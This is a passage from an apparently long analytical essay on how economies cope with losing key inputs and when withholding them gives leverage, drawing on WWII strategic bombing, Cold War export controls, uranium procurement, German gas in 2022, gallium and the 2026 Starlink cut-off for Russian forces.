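In 1943, factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's ball bearings. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which inspected German plants and questioned surviving leaders, the Americans attacked the factories with 200 bombers on 17 August and lost 36. In September the factories produced only 35 per cent as much as before the raid. If bearing makers elsewhere kept up their output, Germany's total production fell by about a third.

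On 14 October the Americans sent 228 bombers, which had to fly beyond the range of their fighter escorts. They lost 62, or more than a quarter, and another 138 came home damaged. They could not sustain many more such losses and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

The Germans put one official in charge of the recovery and gave him unlimited authority to requisition workers and materials. He found that the bombs had wrecked the buildings but spared many of the machine tools. Companies used up their large stocks of bearings while the industry moved to scattered sites, and engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing. Olson noted that many machines had never needed ball bearings, since plain bearings would do. The Survey's investigators found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

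The raids still harmed German production. Harrison and Voth explain that scattered factories were less efficient and needed larger stocks. According to German sources, dispersal cut the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. Schweinfurt is good evidence that an economy can survive a sudden loss of about a third of its bearings. It is much weaker evidence that the German economy could have survived attacks every fortnight, because the four-month pause gave the Germans much of the time they needed to recover.

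A British team's postwar comparison of 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing supports Olson's argument more directly. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 per cent short of output in the others, but war production fell only 6 per cent short. The authorities shifted more than half of the loss onto civilian goods and became better at this over time. The comparison misses any damage that spread from the bombed towns to the rest of the country, so the true losses were probably somewhat larger.

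### Oil

The attack on German oil in 1944 ended very differently. Germany had few oil wells and made most of its fuel from coal. Thirteen synthetic fuel plants, later joined by three small ones, produced all its aviation gasoline. The Americans began bombing them in May and had hit every major plant by July. The table gives the results, along with figures for railways and steel, all from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey.

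| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the synthetic oil plants, tons a month | 316,000 (before the attacks) | 17,000 (September 1944) | 95% |
| Aviation gasoline from these plants, tons a month | 175,000 (April 1944) | 5,000 (September 1944) | 97% |
| Railway cars loaded in a week | 900,000 (August 1944) | 214,000 (March 1945) | 76% |
| Coal cars provided daily in the Essen district | 21,400 (early 1944) | 9,000 (January 1945) | 58% |
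| Steel, tonnes a month | 2,570,000 (July 1944) | 1,000,000 (December 1944) | 61% |

Germany used up almost all its fuel stocks within six months. The air force cut pilot training again, and factories tested new aircraft engines for half an hour instead of two hours. The army began its last western offensive in December without enough fuel to finish it and hoped to capture some from the Allies. Early in 1945 it assembled 1,200 tanks to stop the Red Army at the Vistula, but they had no gasoline and Soviet troops overran them.

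One possible reason for the difference is that Germany also lost the substitutes for synthetic oil. Romania and Hungary had supplied about a quarter of its liquid fuel in 1943. In 1944, bombing and mines in the Danube reduced deliveries from Romania, and in August the Red Army took the oilfields there. Synthetic oil was itself a substitute for oil that Germany could not import, so Germany then had few alternatives left.

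But the loss of Romania cannot be the whole explanation, because the Romanian fields had not been producing Germany's aviation gasoline. The fuel shortage was also much deeper than the bearing shortage, and Germany had been short of oil throughout the war and had already given up most of its less important uses. A synthetic oil plant was one vast connected structure, so the Germans could not divide it among old textile mills as they could a bearing factory.

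Above all, the Allies kept bombing the oil plants. Leuna, the largest, shut down after a raid on 12 May 1944 and was partly working again about ten days later. The Americans hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 per cent of capacity. Raids on 7 and 20 July stopped it again, and each time it restarted within three days. The Germans had as many as 350,000 men repairing and rebuilding oil plants, but the next raid usually came before they had finished. From the first attack to the end of the war, Leuna's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity. The Allies dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, one and a half times the tonnage they dropped on the entire ball-bearing industry. They therefore tested Germany's ability to replace lost inputs much harder in 1944 than in 1943.

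Cutting inessential uses can make up for a lost input only until there are none left to cut, as the loss of the oil plants also shows. The plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. Monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 during 1944. Farmers had received 54 per cent of the supply in the previous crop year. The government first planned to cut their share to 25 per cent, then gave them nothing, which protected the munitions factories for a time. By the end of the year there was no more nitrogen to divert from farmers, and the factories had to fill shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

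### Coal and the railways

Coal powered most of the German economy, and nearly all of it travelled by rail or water. Mierzejewski (2007) argues in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* that German industry was extraordinarily dependent on timely distribution. From September 1944 the Allies bombed railway yards, bridges and trains on a scale they had not attempted in Germany before. By February 1945 almost no coal was leaving the Ruhr, the main mining district. The railways began to confiscate coal from their customers, but their stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half.

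In this case, the Allies also attacked the substitute at the same time: the canals and rivers that had carried between a fifth and a quarter of German freight. On 23 September bombing closed the canals between the Ruhr and central Germany, and in October a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, blocking the Rhine. Road haulage could not make up the loss because it had carried less than 3 per cent of the freight.

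Railways also differ from bearings and fuel because a factory that loses its usual supplier needs transport to bring parts from another. Industries that had scattered to escape the bombers needed more transport than before. When the trains stopped, almost everything else became harder to replace. In the formula, an attack on transport lowers σ throughout the economy.

The shortage took some time to affect factories with large stocks. German plants built 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles in December 1944, more than in any other month of the war, although monthly steel output had fallen by 61 per cent since July. About 490,000 of the 1,570,000 tonnes lost came from territory that Germany no longer held, so bombing cannot account for the entire fall.

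The approaching armies make it hard to say how much bombing contributed to the wider collapse. The British team tried to separate the two by estimating what German industry could have produced on the territory Germany still held. Harrison and Voth report that this potential began to decline only in early 1945, while actual war production was already falling in late 1944. The team also compared 31 railway districts and found that shipments had collapsed in the 23 the Allies had bombed but not in the other eight. War production fell a month or two after railway shipments did. This is strong evidence for the railway explanation, though the team's leader, Solly Zuckerman, had argued during the war for bombing railways and so had an interest in the result.

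The scale of the attack also mattered. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, notes that three-quarters of the Allied bombs dropped on Germany's economic targets fell in the last year of the war. Harrison and Voth suggest that civilians absorbed the whole loss until the spring of 1943, and that war production suffered only slightly for another year. From mid-1944 there was little left to take from civilians. Ground fighting hastened this, because factories also had to replace what the army lost in battle. Harrison concludes that economic warfare usually complemented combat and rarely replaced it.

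Planners could also overestimate how easily an input could be replaced. The Allies never made German power stations a main target, partly because they thought the grid could switch electricity from one region to another. The Survey's investigators decided after the war that this was wrong. Supplies were already precarious, and destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Nobody can know what the Germans would have improvised in response, but confidential wartime German records show that officials worried the Allies would discover the weakness.

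### Rubber and gas

Early in 1942, Japan captured the plantations in South-East Asia that had provided nearly all of the United States' natural rubber. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, but the country had very few factories for it. The government paid companies to build more, and by 1944 synthetic rubber met most of the country's needs. In the meantime, the army relied on a stockpile, while civilians faced tyre rationing and a low speed limit. The government also rationed petrol in much of the country, mainly to reduce tyre wear.

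Nearly all the delay came from construction. If the stockpile had been much smaller, or the new plants had taken a few years longer to build, the loss might have limited the American war effort even though chemists knew how to make a substitute.

Germany had solved the same problem earlier with four synthetic rubber plants and stocks for two or three months at most, but its plants were within reach of bombers. A raid in June 1943 closed the Hüls plant for a month, and the plant needed seven months to return to full production. In 1944 Hüls lost the gas it received from nearby oil plants, and the largest rubber plant stopped when it lost its hydrogen supply from Leuna. By the end of the year, German rubber output had fallen to about a sixth of its peak. Even so, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that a lack of rubber had limited the army before the war ended. The American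 programme succeeded partly because no enemy could bomb the factories during construction.

In 2022 Germany had to replace Russian natural gas, which had made up about half of its gas imports. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and several colleagues estimated the effect of stopping all Russian energy imports at once. They predicted a recession smaller than the pandemic recession of 2020. Their argument depended on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If gas had to be used in fixed proportions with other inputs (σ = 0), a large loss of gas would cause an equally large loss of output in everything that used it, but even a very low elasticity above zero would make the damage far smaller. Industrialists who knew the factories well disagreed and warned of mass unemployment, because a chemical plant cannot simply run on something else.

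Russia reduced its deliveries that summer and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from Norway and other neighbours, opened a terminal for liquefied gas in December and burned more coal. Households turned down their heating. Chemical companies cut production, and some imported ammonia instead of making it from gas. The government did not have to ration gas, and the economy avoided the collapse that the industrialists had feared.

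The outcome was much closer to the economists' forecast, but it was not a clean test. The economists had considered an immediate stop in the spring, whereas Germany had until the end of August to fill its storage, and the winter was mild. Large subsidies also softened the effect of high prices, and some energy-intensive factories never recovered their former output. The industrialists were right that many individual plants could not replace gas, but they gave too little weight to customers' ability to buy the plants' products elsewhere.

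### Cheap inputs

It is tempting to judge the danger of losing an input by what it costs. Akimitsu gives a formula that shows when this works. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, x the amount of the input that it contains, and p the input's price. The input's share of the cost is

θ = p × x / C

and θ is also the percentage by which the product's cost rises when the input's price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a machine costs £1,000 to make and contains one £1 component, so that θ is 0.001. If the component becomes ten times as expensive, the machine costs £1,009. Hardly any customer would notice. But if the maker cannot get the component at all, and the machine does not work without it, he loses a £1,000 machine for want of a £1 part.

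The cost share describes the effect of a small change from normal supply. As the shortage deepens, each remaining unit becomes more valuable. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, losing the first 1 per cent of the input reduces output by only 0.1 per cent. Once half the input is gone, losing another 1 per cent of what remains reduces output by 0.98 per cent. Multiplying the original cost share by the size of the cut would give a 5 per cent loss of output from halving the input, but the actual loss is 36 per cent.

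Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal used in some computer chips. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, and no other material can replace it in the uses he considers. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Chipmakers can easily afford the higher price, so Akimitsu sees the danger in losing the supply rather than in the price.

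He is right that the price matters little, but a low cost share also helps the buyer. Chipmakers can outbid almost anyone else for whatever gallium is still on the market, and they can stockpile it cheaply. If the maker of the £1,000 machine builds a thousand a year, he could stock two years' worth of components for £2,000. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and refineries outside China already process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need extra equipment but no new mines, so a chipmaker's stock would have to last only until they had installed that equipment.

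## What it takes to keep an input from others

A Chinese ban on gallium exports hurts a foreign chipmaker only if no trader in a third country sells it the metal. Whether a country can keep an input from a particular buyer depends on laws, allies, customs officers and sometimes geology, and is hard to predict from the country's share of production, however large.

### What a concentration index measures

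Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. The first line below is for a market with four equal suppliers, and the second for a market with one large supplier and three small ones:

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500

70² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 5,200

A single supplier scores 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is four in the first market and about 1.9 in the second. According to Akimitsu, American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so both markets would qualify.

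The score depends on what one counts as a supplier. Ten equal firms score 1,000 when counted by firm, but if all ten are in one country, the score by country is 10,000, and that country's government may be able to stop them all from exporting. In Akimitsu's figures for developers of leading AI models, the index by organisation was around 490 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the models that year and American ones 41 per cent, so the index by country was at least 48² + 41² = 3,985.

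A supplier with a perfect score may still have very little control. Suppose one mine produces all the salt in a region, and its owner wants to stop a certain butcher from getting any. The owner sells to grocers, who sell to anyone. If he makes them promise to refuse the butcher, the butcher can send his sister-in-law, and the owner will find out only if someone notices that she buys an unusual amount. A grocer may also break the promise because he wants the butcher's money. And if the butcher is desperate enough, he may dig for salt on his own land. The index would stay at 10,000 until he started producing some, so the owner couldn't use it to see the threat coming.

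Akimitsu argues that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it. This is true, but the index records only who supplies the input now, not who could start supplying it next year.

The mine's owner controls his salt by possession, since he can leave it in the ground. But to control a whole supply this way, a buyer has to purchase all of it, including what he can't use. Governments more often rely on jurisdiction, their legal authority over suppliers, which lets them forbid firms to sell to an enemy without owning anything. This costs the treasury little, though the firms lose the sales. Foreign firms can ignore the order unless their own governments issue it too. Some products also allow technical control, because they stop working unless the supplier keeps sending a signal, a password or an update. The supplier can switch off a device that is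 already in enemy hands if it can identify the device.

### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium ore around the world. They also wanted thorium, a metal that can be turned into a form of uranium suitable for bombs. The Trust's chairman was Leslie Groves, the American general who led the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. He wanted to secure ore for the project and keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

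Groves first had to find out where the uranium was. In a secret survey called the Murray Hill Area Project, his staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

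In December 1945 Groves reported the results to Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. His secret letter, since published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, gave these approximate shares:

| Uranium | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing it | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
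| Large low-grade deposits, ten or more years ahead, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

If the Trust countries count as one supplier, their 97 per cent gives an HHI of at least 97² = 9,409. But the 97 per cent covered only countries that were already producing uranium. Few people had ever looked for more because, as Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, uranium had served mainly as a yellow pigment before the war.

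Groves told Patterson that complete control was impossible and that new deposits might turn up in China, Manchuria or Portuguese West Africa. But he considered Soviet ore so poor that the Soviet Union could probably use it only if it ignored the cost completely.

In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave several estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. In September he allowed up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need five to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 if it worked in complete secrecy. His belief in the ore monopoly supported these estimates, but it is hard to say how much. He could not mention the Trust in public, so he talked about weak Soviet industry and poor engineers instead. Gordin thinks Groves really did give industry too much weight, since large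 construction projects were his speciality. Forecasters who knew fewer secrets generally expected a Soviet bomb sooner. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz guessed that it would take five years.

The Soviet Union began with very little uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes how Soviet scientists had searched for decades, mostly in a part of Central Asia where the ore was poor and scattered. In 1944 the secret police took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them, but in the spring of 1945 the police counted only 430 tons of available ore.

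The end of the war gave the Soviet Union access to much better deposits in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. According to Wismut, the mining company that later worked the deposits, a Soviet-led department began looking for uranium in Saxony on 14 September 1945, almost three months before Groves wrote to Patterson. The Saxon mines produced 17.2 tons of uranium in 1946. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, which would have taken nearly six years to mine at that rate. But the Soviet authorities did disregard the cost, and by about 1950 Wismut had around 200,000 workers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet Union first had enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment in 1948.

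The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter. An American estimate from October 1946, quoted in a later CIA history, had put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Three weeks after the test, analysts were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, blames the error largely on poor intelligence. Many estimates relied entirely on what the American and German projects had achieved, with no information from the Soviet Union.

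The Trust's attempt failed because it did not meet the third condition for leverage, that the holder can keep the input from the user. Soviet scientists needed uranium and had no practical substitute. The Trust could refuse to sell them Congolese ore, but it could not keep them from getting ore in territory the Red Army occupied. One could also say that the second condition failed, since new mines replaced the missing supply in time. Both conditions failed in this case because the Trust could not stop those mines from opening.

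The purchases may still have been worthwhile. Gordin and Mellor both think a uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project in its first years, though neither estimates by how much. The Trust deserves credit only for the part of the shortage it caused. Soviet domestic ore would have been just as poor without it, and the Soviet Union did not find a rich and secure deposit at home until 1963. Belgium might also have refused to sell to Stalin anyway.

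### Trade through neutral countries

The Trust could concentrate on a few mines. During the Second World War, Britain and its allies also had to keep a wide range of ordinary goods from Germany, and neutral countries produced or carried many of them.

Allied warships drove German merchant ships from the North Sea, but they could not control the Baltic, which Sweden used to trade with Germany. They also could not stop overland trade with the Soviet Union, Germany's partner until Germany invaded it in June 1941. After France fell in June 1940, the Royal Navy could no longer watch the whole coast of western Europe. Harrison and Voth describe how the Allies moved from "control at sea" to "control at source", which meant regulating what neutral countries sent to Germany.

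One instrument was the navicert, a certificate that a shipper obtained in advance for a vessel and its cargo. A ship with a navicert could pass the blockade. The navy could seize a ship without one and hold it until a prize court ruled on the ship and its cargo. The Allies also kept a blacklist of supposedly neutral firms that they considered hostile. A blacklisted firm lost access to every market under Allied control, so a neutral merchant had a strong reason to cooperate even if his ships never met a British warship.

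A navicert could not stop a neutral country from unloading a cargo and sending it on to Germany by train. To prevent this, the Allies needed agreements with the neutral governments. In 1939 Britain agreed to let Sweden import as much as it had before the war. In return, Sweden agreed to export no more to Germany than before the war, and not to re-export goods that might have military uses.

Both limits were necessary. If only imports had been limited, Swedish farmers could have sold their own butter to Germany and eaten imported fats instead. A limit on exports alone would have let Sweden import far more than it needed, leaving plenty to smuggle. The limits also made diversion easier to detect, because officials could compare a country's total imports with its peacetime needs instead of tracking every shipment.

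The agreement was not meant to stop Sweden's normal exports of iron ore to Germany, which continued through most of the war. Britain had less influence over Sweden while Germany still seemed likely to win. Switzerland, another neutral neighbour, could also keep supplying Germany with war materials.

The Allies failed to keep Swedish ore from Germany, but success would probably have achieved much less than they hoped. Early in the war, many people believed that German industry would collapse within weeks without the ore. Harrison and Voth write that the historian Alan Milward discredited this idea in 1967.

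### Computers for the Soviet bloc

In the late 1940s, the United States and its allies began coordinating their restrictions on exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The restrictions originally covered goods ranging from needles to anchors, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, but members later narrowed them to advanced technology, including computers.

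CoCom was an informal body whose decisions did not bind its members, so the United States had to keep persuading them. By the 1970s the European members wanted to sell computers to the East. To keep Britain in the system, the United States let it export its slower models while strictly controlling the faster ones.

Some companies evaded the controls. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes how Soviet buyers and Western businesspeople formed dummy companies that bought computers legally and smuggled them east. In the best-known breach, the Japanese company Toshiba and Kongsberg of Norway supplied $17 million of machine tools that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, is sceptical of the $30 billion estimate of the damage, which assumed that the United States would have to replace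 its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

Despite these leaks, the Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributes most of the lag to Soviet choices. The country had a modern type of computer working in 1951, only a year after the United States, but for the next decade its military and industrial leaders saw little use for computers beyond scientific and engineering calculations. Soviet factories built perhaps 3,000 of two important models, the M-20 and M-220, over about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them, since the technical secrets of the transistor had spread quickly through the West.

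By the late 1960s, Soviet leaders wanted computers in large numbers. They and their allies decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, the range that dominated the Western market. Western governments could do little to prevent this. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, much of the technical information was public, and several communist countries had legally bought some of the smaller models with their software. Goodman argues that there was "no effective way to deny" them the software, and that a serious attempt would have harmed the United States more than the Soviet Union.

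The first copies went into production around 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the originals. The Soviet bloc then set out to copy System/370, which IBM had introduced in 1970, and had prototypes of at least three models by the end of 1978. It was therefore no closer to catching up.

A country that wants to copy a design needs only a few machines and their manuals, so even small leaks can defeat the controls. Equipping an entire economy takes many thousands of machines, which are much harder to smuggle. But according to Goodman, the Soviet Union was already producing more computers by 1979 than it could adequately support. More imports would not have helped much without more technicians, better software and managers who wanted to use the computers. Merton similarly reports that years after Xerox had sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, a 1975 survey found many of them unused,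 while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. Merton reports that the agency mainly blamed Soviet production and management, and considered export controls only "possibly" a factor.

Other authors consider the controls more effective. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. Leese (2023) treats the embargo as a real disadvantage for the Soviet Union, which bought and stole computer technology instead of creating its own. Soviet officials also lobbied hard against the controls, and Merton considers this lobbying perhaps the best indirect evidence that the controls worked.

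These views are partly compatible with Goodman's. A country that copies its rival's old machines will stay behind, and the controls may have encouraged copying by making it harder to work with Western companies. But the Soviet leadership also chose to limit contact with the West, and its travel restrictions stopped many specialists from learning abroad. The controls probably widened a gap that Soviet decisions had created.

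### Switching off Starlink

Once a smuggled computer had reached Moscow, the manufacturer could not stop anyone from using it. But a Starlink terminal, a small dish that connects to the internet through satellites owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is useless if SpaceX stops serving it.

Ukrainian forces use Starlink in their war with Russia. Russian forces also had thousands of terminals, which smugglers had obtained on the black market in Central Asia, according to TechSpot. The Russians put terminals on drones, which made the drones harder to jam and let operators steer them in real time. From late 2025 they published videos of similar drones hitting targets 50 to 250 km behind the front, The Insider reports.

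SpaceX could not turn off the service over Ukraine without disconnecting the Ukrainians as well. The solution was a "white list" of Ukrainian terminals that would keep working (Washington Times, 2026). By 31 January 2026, terminals moving faster than 90 km an hour no longer received a signal, which affected drones in flight. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that all unregistered terminals would lose service, and SpaceX cut them off on 5 February.

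Any Ukrainian unit that failed to register would also have lost its connection, so the scheme could easily have hurt Ukraine's own army. But the vast majority registered in time and had no serious problems, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, a ministerial adviser cited by OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw.

The cut-off clearly disrupted Russian communications. Ukrainian officials had an interest in claiming this, but a Russian military channel also complained of a "massive failure of terminals", quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian officer said that Russian drone pilots now had to relay information by radio and that he could intercept their messages.

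The effect on the fighting is less certain. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian forces were attacking less in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). One man interviewed for the BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* thought Russian forces had lost half their offensive capacity, but the BBC cautioned that it was still early to judge.

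Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February. Some sources believed they had advanced 5 km into Russian positions, but others, including the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState, said neither side controlled the disputed towns (Wilk and Żochowski, *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, 2026). The Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026), thought the outage had helped Ukraine carry out a series of counterattacks. But *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*, a report by Axel Springer journalists, described these as local and found no fundamental shift along the front. The effect of the outage is also hard to separate from that of the attacks, since Ukraine was exploiting the confusion while it lasted.

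Russian forces began to adapt within days. On 9 February Beskrestnov announced that they were delivering large numbers of their own satellite terminals to the front. Remote disconnection takes effect almost at once, so it can catch an enemy unprepared, but the enemy immediately starts looking for a replacement. Ukraine probably gained more by attacking that week than it would have by waiting a few months.

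Ukraine also could not cut off service itself, so Fedorov had to ask a private American company for help. Ukraine's own terminals work only as long as that company is willing to serve them.

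## When withholding an input becomes leverage

When SpaceX cut off the Russian terminals, nobody demanded anything from the Russian army. Ukraine wanted to weaken the army's ability to fight, and this kind of denial can succeed whatever the enemy decides. A government that withholds an input to change the target's decision is using coercion, which works best if the target gives in before any delivery stops. A government can also keep supplying the input on conditions, as Britain did in 1939 when it let Swedish imports through the blockade in return for limits on Swedish exports to Germany.

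These aims call for different methods. A surprise cut-off works well for denial because the target has no time to stockpile, but poorly for coercion because the target suffers before anyone has told it how to avoid the loss. Conditional access requires deliveries to continue, since a buyer who receives nothing has nothing to lose by breaking the terms.

### When a threat works

Suppose the hotels on an island get their fresh water through a pipe from a town on the mainland. The town wants them to give up a beach that its fishermen use, which would cost the hotels £600,000. Without water they would lose £100,000 a week, and they would need eight weeks and £200,000 to install a desalination plant. Defying the town would therefore cost them

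8 × £100,000 + £200,000 = £1,000,000

and they would do better to give up the beach. If they could install the plant in three weeks for the same price, defiance would cost only £500,000 and they would refuse. In general, a target has reason to yield if

loss per week × weeks needed to adapt + cost of adapting > cost of yielding

The town must also be able to bear its own loss. If it sells the hotels £20,000 worth of water a week, an eight-week cut-off costs it £160,000, and the hotels may never buy from it again. If the beach is worth only £100,000 to the town, the hotels will probably not believe the threat.

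Maggiori (2026), an economist at Stanford, similarly defines "micro power" as the costliest action that a dominant country can demand before the target refuses, which is £1 million in the example. His case is ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines that depends on American suppliers. The American government can threaten ASML with tighter export rules unless the company stops selling to Chinese chipmakers, so control of some parts gives the government influence over who gets the finished machines. Maggiori also describes "macro power", the ability to get many firms to do something that costs each of them little. Their combined actions may change prices or quantities enough to benefit the country a great deal.

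The inequality assumes that the hotels can only yield or adapt. They might instead send men to seize the pumping station. They might also expect the town to demand their harbour next year, in which case giving up the beach would cost them more than £600,000.

### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade strengthens a country by supplying it with useful goods and by making its partners afraid of losing the trade. This fear gives the country influence only if its partners need the trade more than it does. In the late 1930s, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of German trade. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new buyers for most of its exports, while Germany would have been little affected.

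British officials had made similar comparisons in 1911 while planning for a possible war with Germany, as the political scientist Mariya Grinberg describes in *Trade in War*. Germany supplied about a tenth of Britain's imports and Britain about a twelfth of Germany's, which looked fairly equal. But when the officials went through the trade product by product, they found that each country depended on the other for particular goods. Britain needed German sugar because the rest of the world could not export enough to replace it, while Germans could eat the sugar they no longer exported. Germany needed wool from Britain and its colonies because its mills lacked the machinery to process South American wool.

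Ernest Liu and David Yang recently tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). They find that China has an outsized ability to pressure its partners by threatening to disrupt trade, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

### Hubs

Many international transactions pass through a few intermediaries, whose importance bilateral trade figures do not show. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such hubs can arise without anyone planning them. A bank that wants to exchange payment messages will join the network that most other banks already use, so the largest network attracts most newcomers. A rival with a better service must then persuade many banks to switch at about the same time. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian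 company whose messages banks use to arrange transfers.

A government with legal authority over a hub can exclude an adversary from it, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". It can also gather information from what passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect". After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The two uses partly conflict, because a disconnected bank no longer sends messages over the network that a government could monitor.

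The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected other hubs to develop and these inequalities to shrink. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks reinforce themselves and are hard to change in the short to medium term. They exclude from their argument ordinary commodities that have many sellers and need no shared network. Metals that only a few refineries produce don't need a shared network either. Buyers don't care which refinery others use, so a new refinery can win customers one at a time, unlike a new payment network, which is useful to each customer only if others use it too.

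### Threats joined together

Hirschman's theory and Farrell and Newman's both concern how a country can use a particular dependence. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models a dominant country that combines several dependences, and whose power comes from coordinating threats across otherwise separate economic relationships.

Suppose a foreign manufacturer borrows from a bank and rents software from another company, both in the same country. Losing either the loan or the software would cost the manufacturer £5 million. That country's government wants the manufacturer to stop selling to a certain customer, which would cost it £8 million. Neither the bank nor the software company could force it to stop by threatening to withdraw alone. But a government that can order both to withdraw can threaten a loss of £10 million, so the manufacturer gives in.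 Losing both may cost even more than £10 million, because without the loan the manufacturer cannot pay anyone to write replacement software.

In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the same economists find that power rises disproportionately as a country approaches control of the entire supply of an input. The CES formula shows why. For an input with a weight of 0.1 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the user's output after losing part of the supply is

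1/(0.1/X + 0.9)

where X is the share that remains. A holder with 80 per cent of the supply can reduce output by 29 per cent, and a holder with 95 per cent can reduce it by 66 per cent. By raising the share from other sources from 5 to 20 per cent, the user therefore cuts the possible damage by more than half, although it still buys most of the input from the same country. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few key inputs, with little overall loss of trade.

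They also estimate that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. This may help explain Liu and Yang's result, since a measure based on trade would leave out much of what the United States can threaten to withhold.

### What enemies still sell each other

Countries often keep trading with an enemy after war begins. According to Grinberg, whether they trade a product depends on how long the enemy would need to turn it into military strength and how much revenue the seller would lose by stopping. The conversion time includes ordering, transport and manufacture. If the enemy benefits only through taxes, its government also needs time to collect and spend the money. Wheat can become bread in less than a day, while a metal bolt takes about 22 months to become part of an F-35 fighter. Stockpiles lengthen the conversion time, because an army with a month's supply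 of gunpowder has no immediate use for more.

In Grinberg's theory, a government stops trade in a product if the enemy could convert it into military capability before the war is likely to end and if losing the trade would not endanger the government's long-term security. The government accepts larger losses when it is fighting for survival.

In 1914 Britain expected a short war on the Continent. At first it banned the sale of ammunition, aircraft and surgical bandages to the enemy, but not machine guns, shipbuilding materials or tools for digging trenches. Early in 1915 British leaders realised that the western front had stalled, and they banned many more products. They eventually banned even bakery utensils that contained tinplate, which the enemy could melt down or reuse. Trade with the enemy did not stop completely until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

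Britain expected the next war to last at least three years and banned nearly all trade with Germany from the start. But *Trade in War* reports that Britain still licensed imports of German dyes and of spare parts for German-made machines. British textile mills needed the dyes, and textile exports earned the foreign currency that paid for essential imports.

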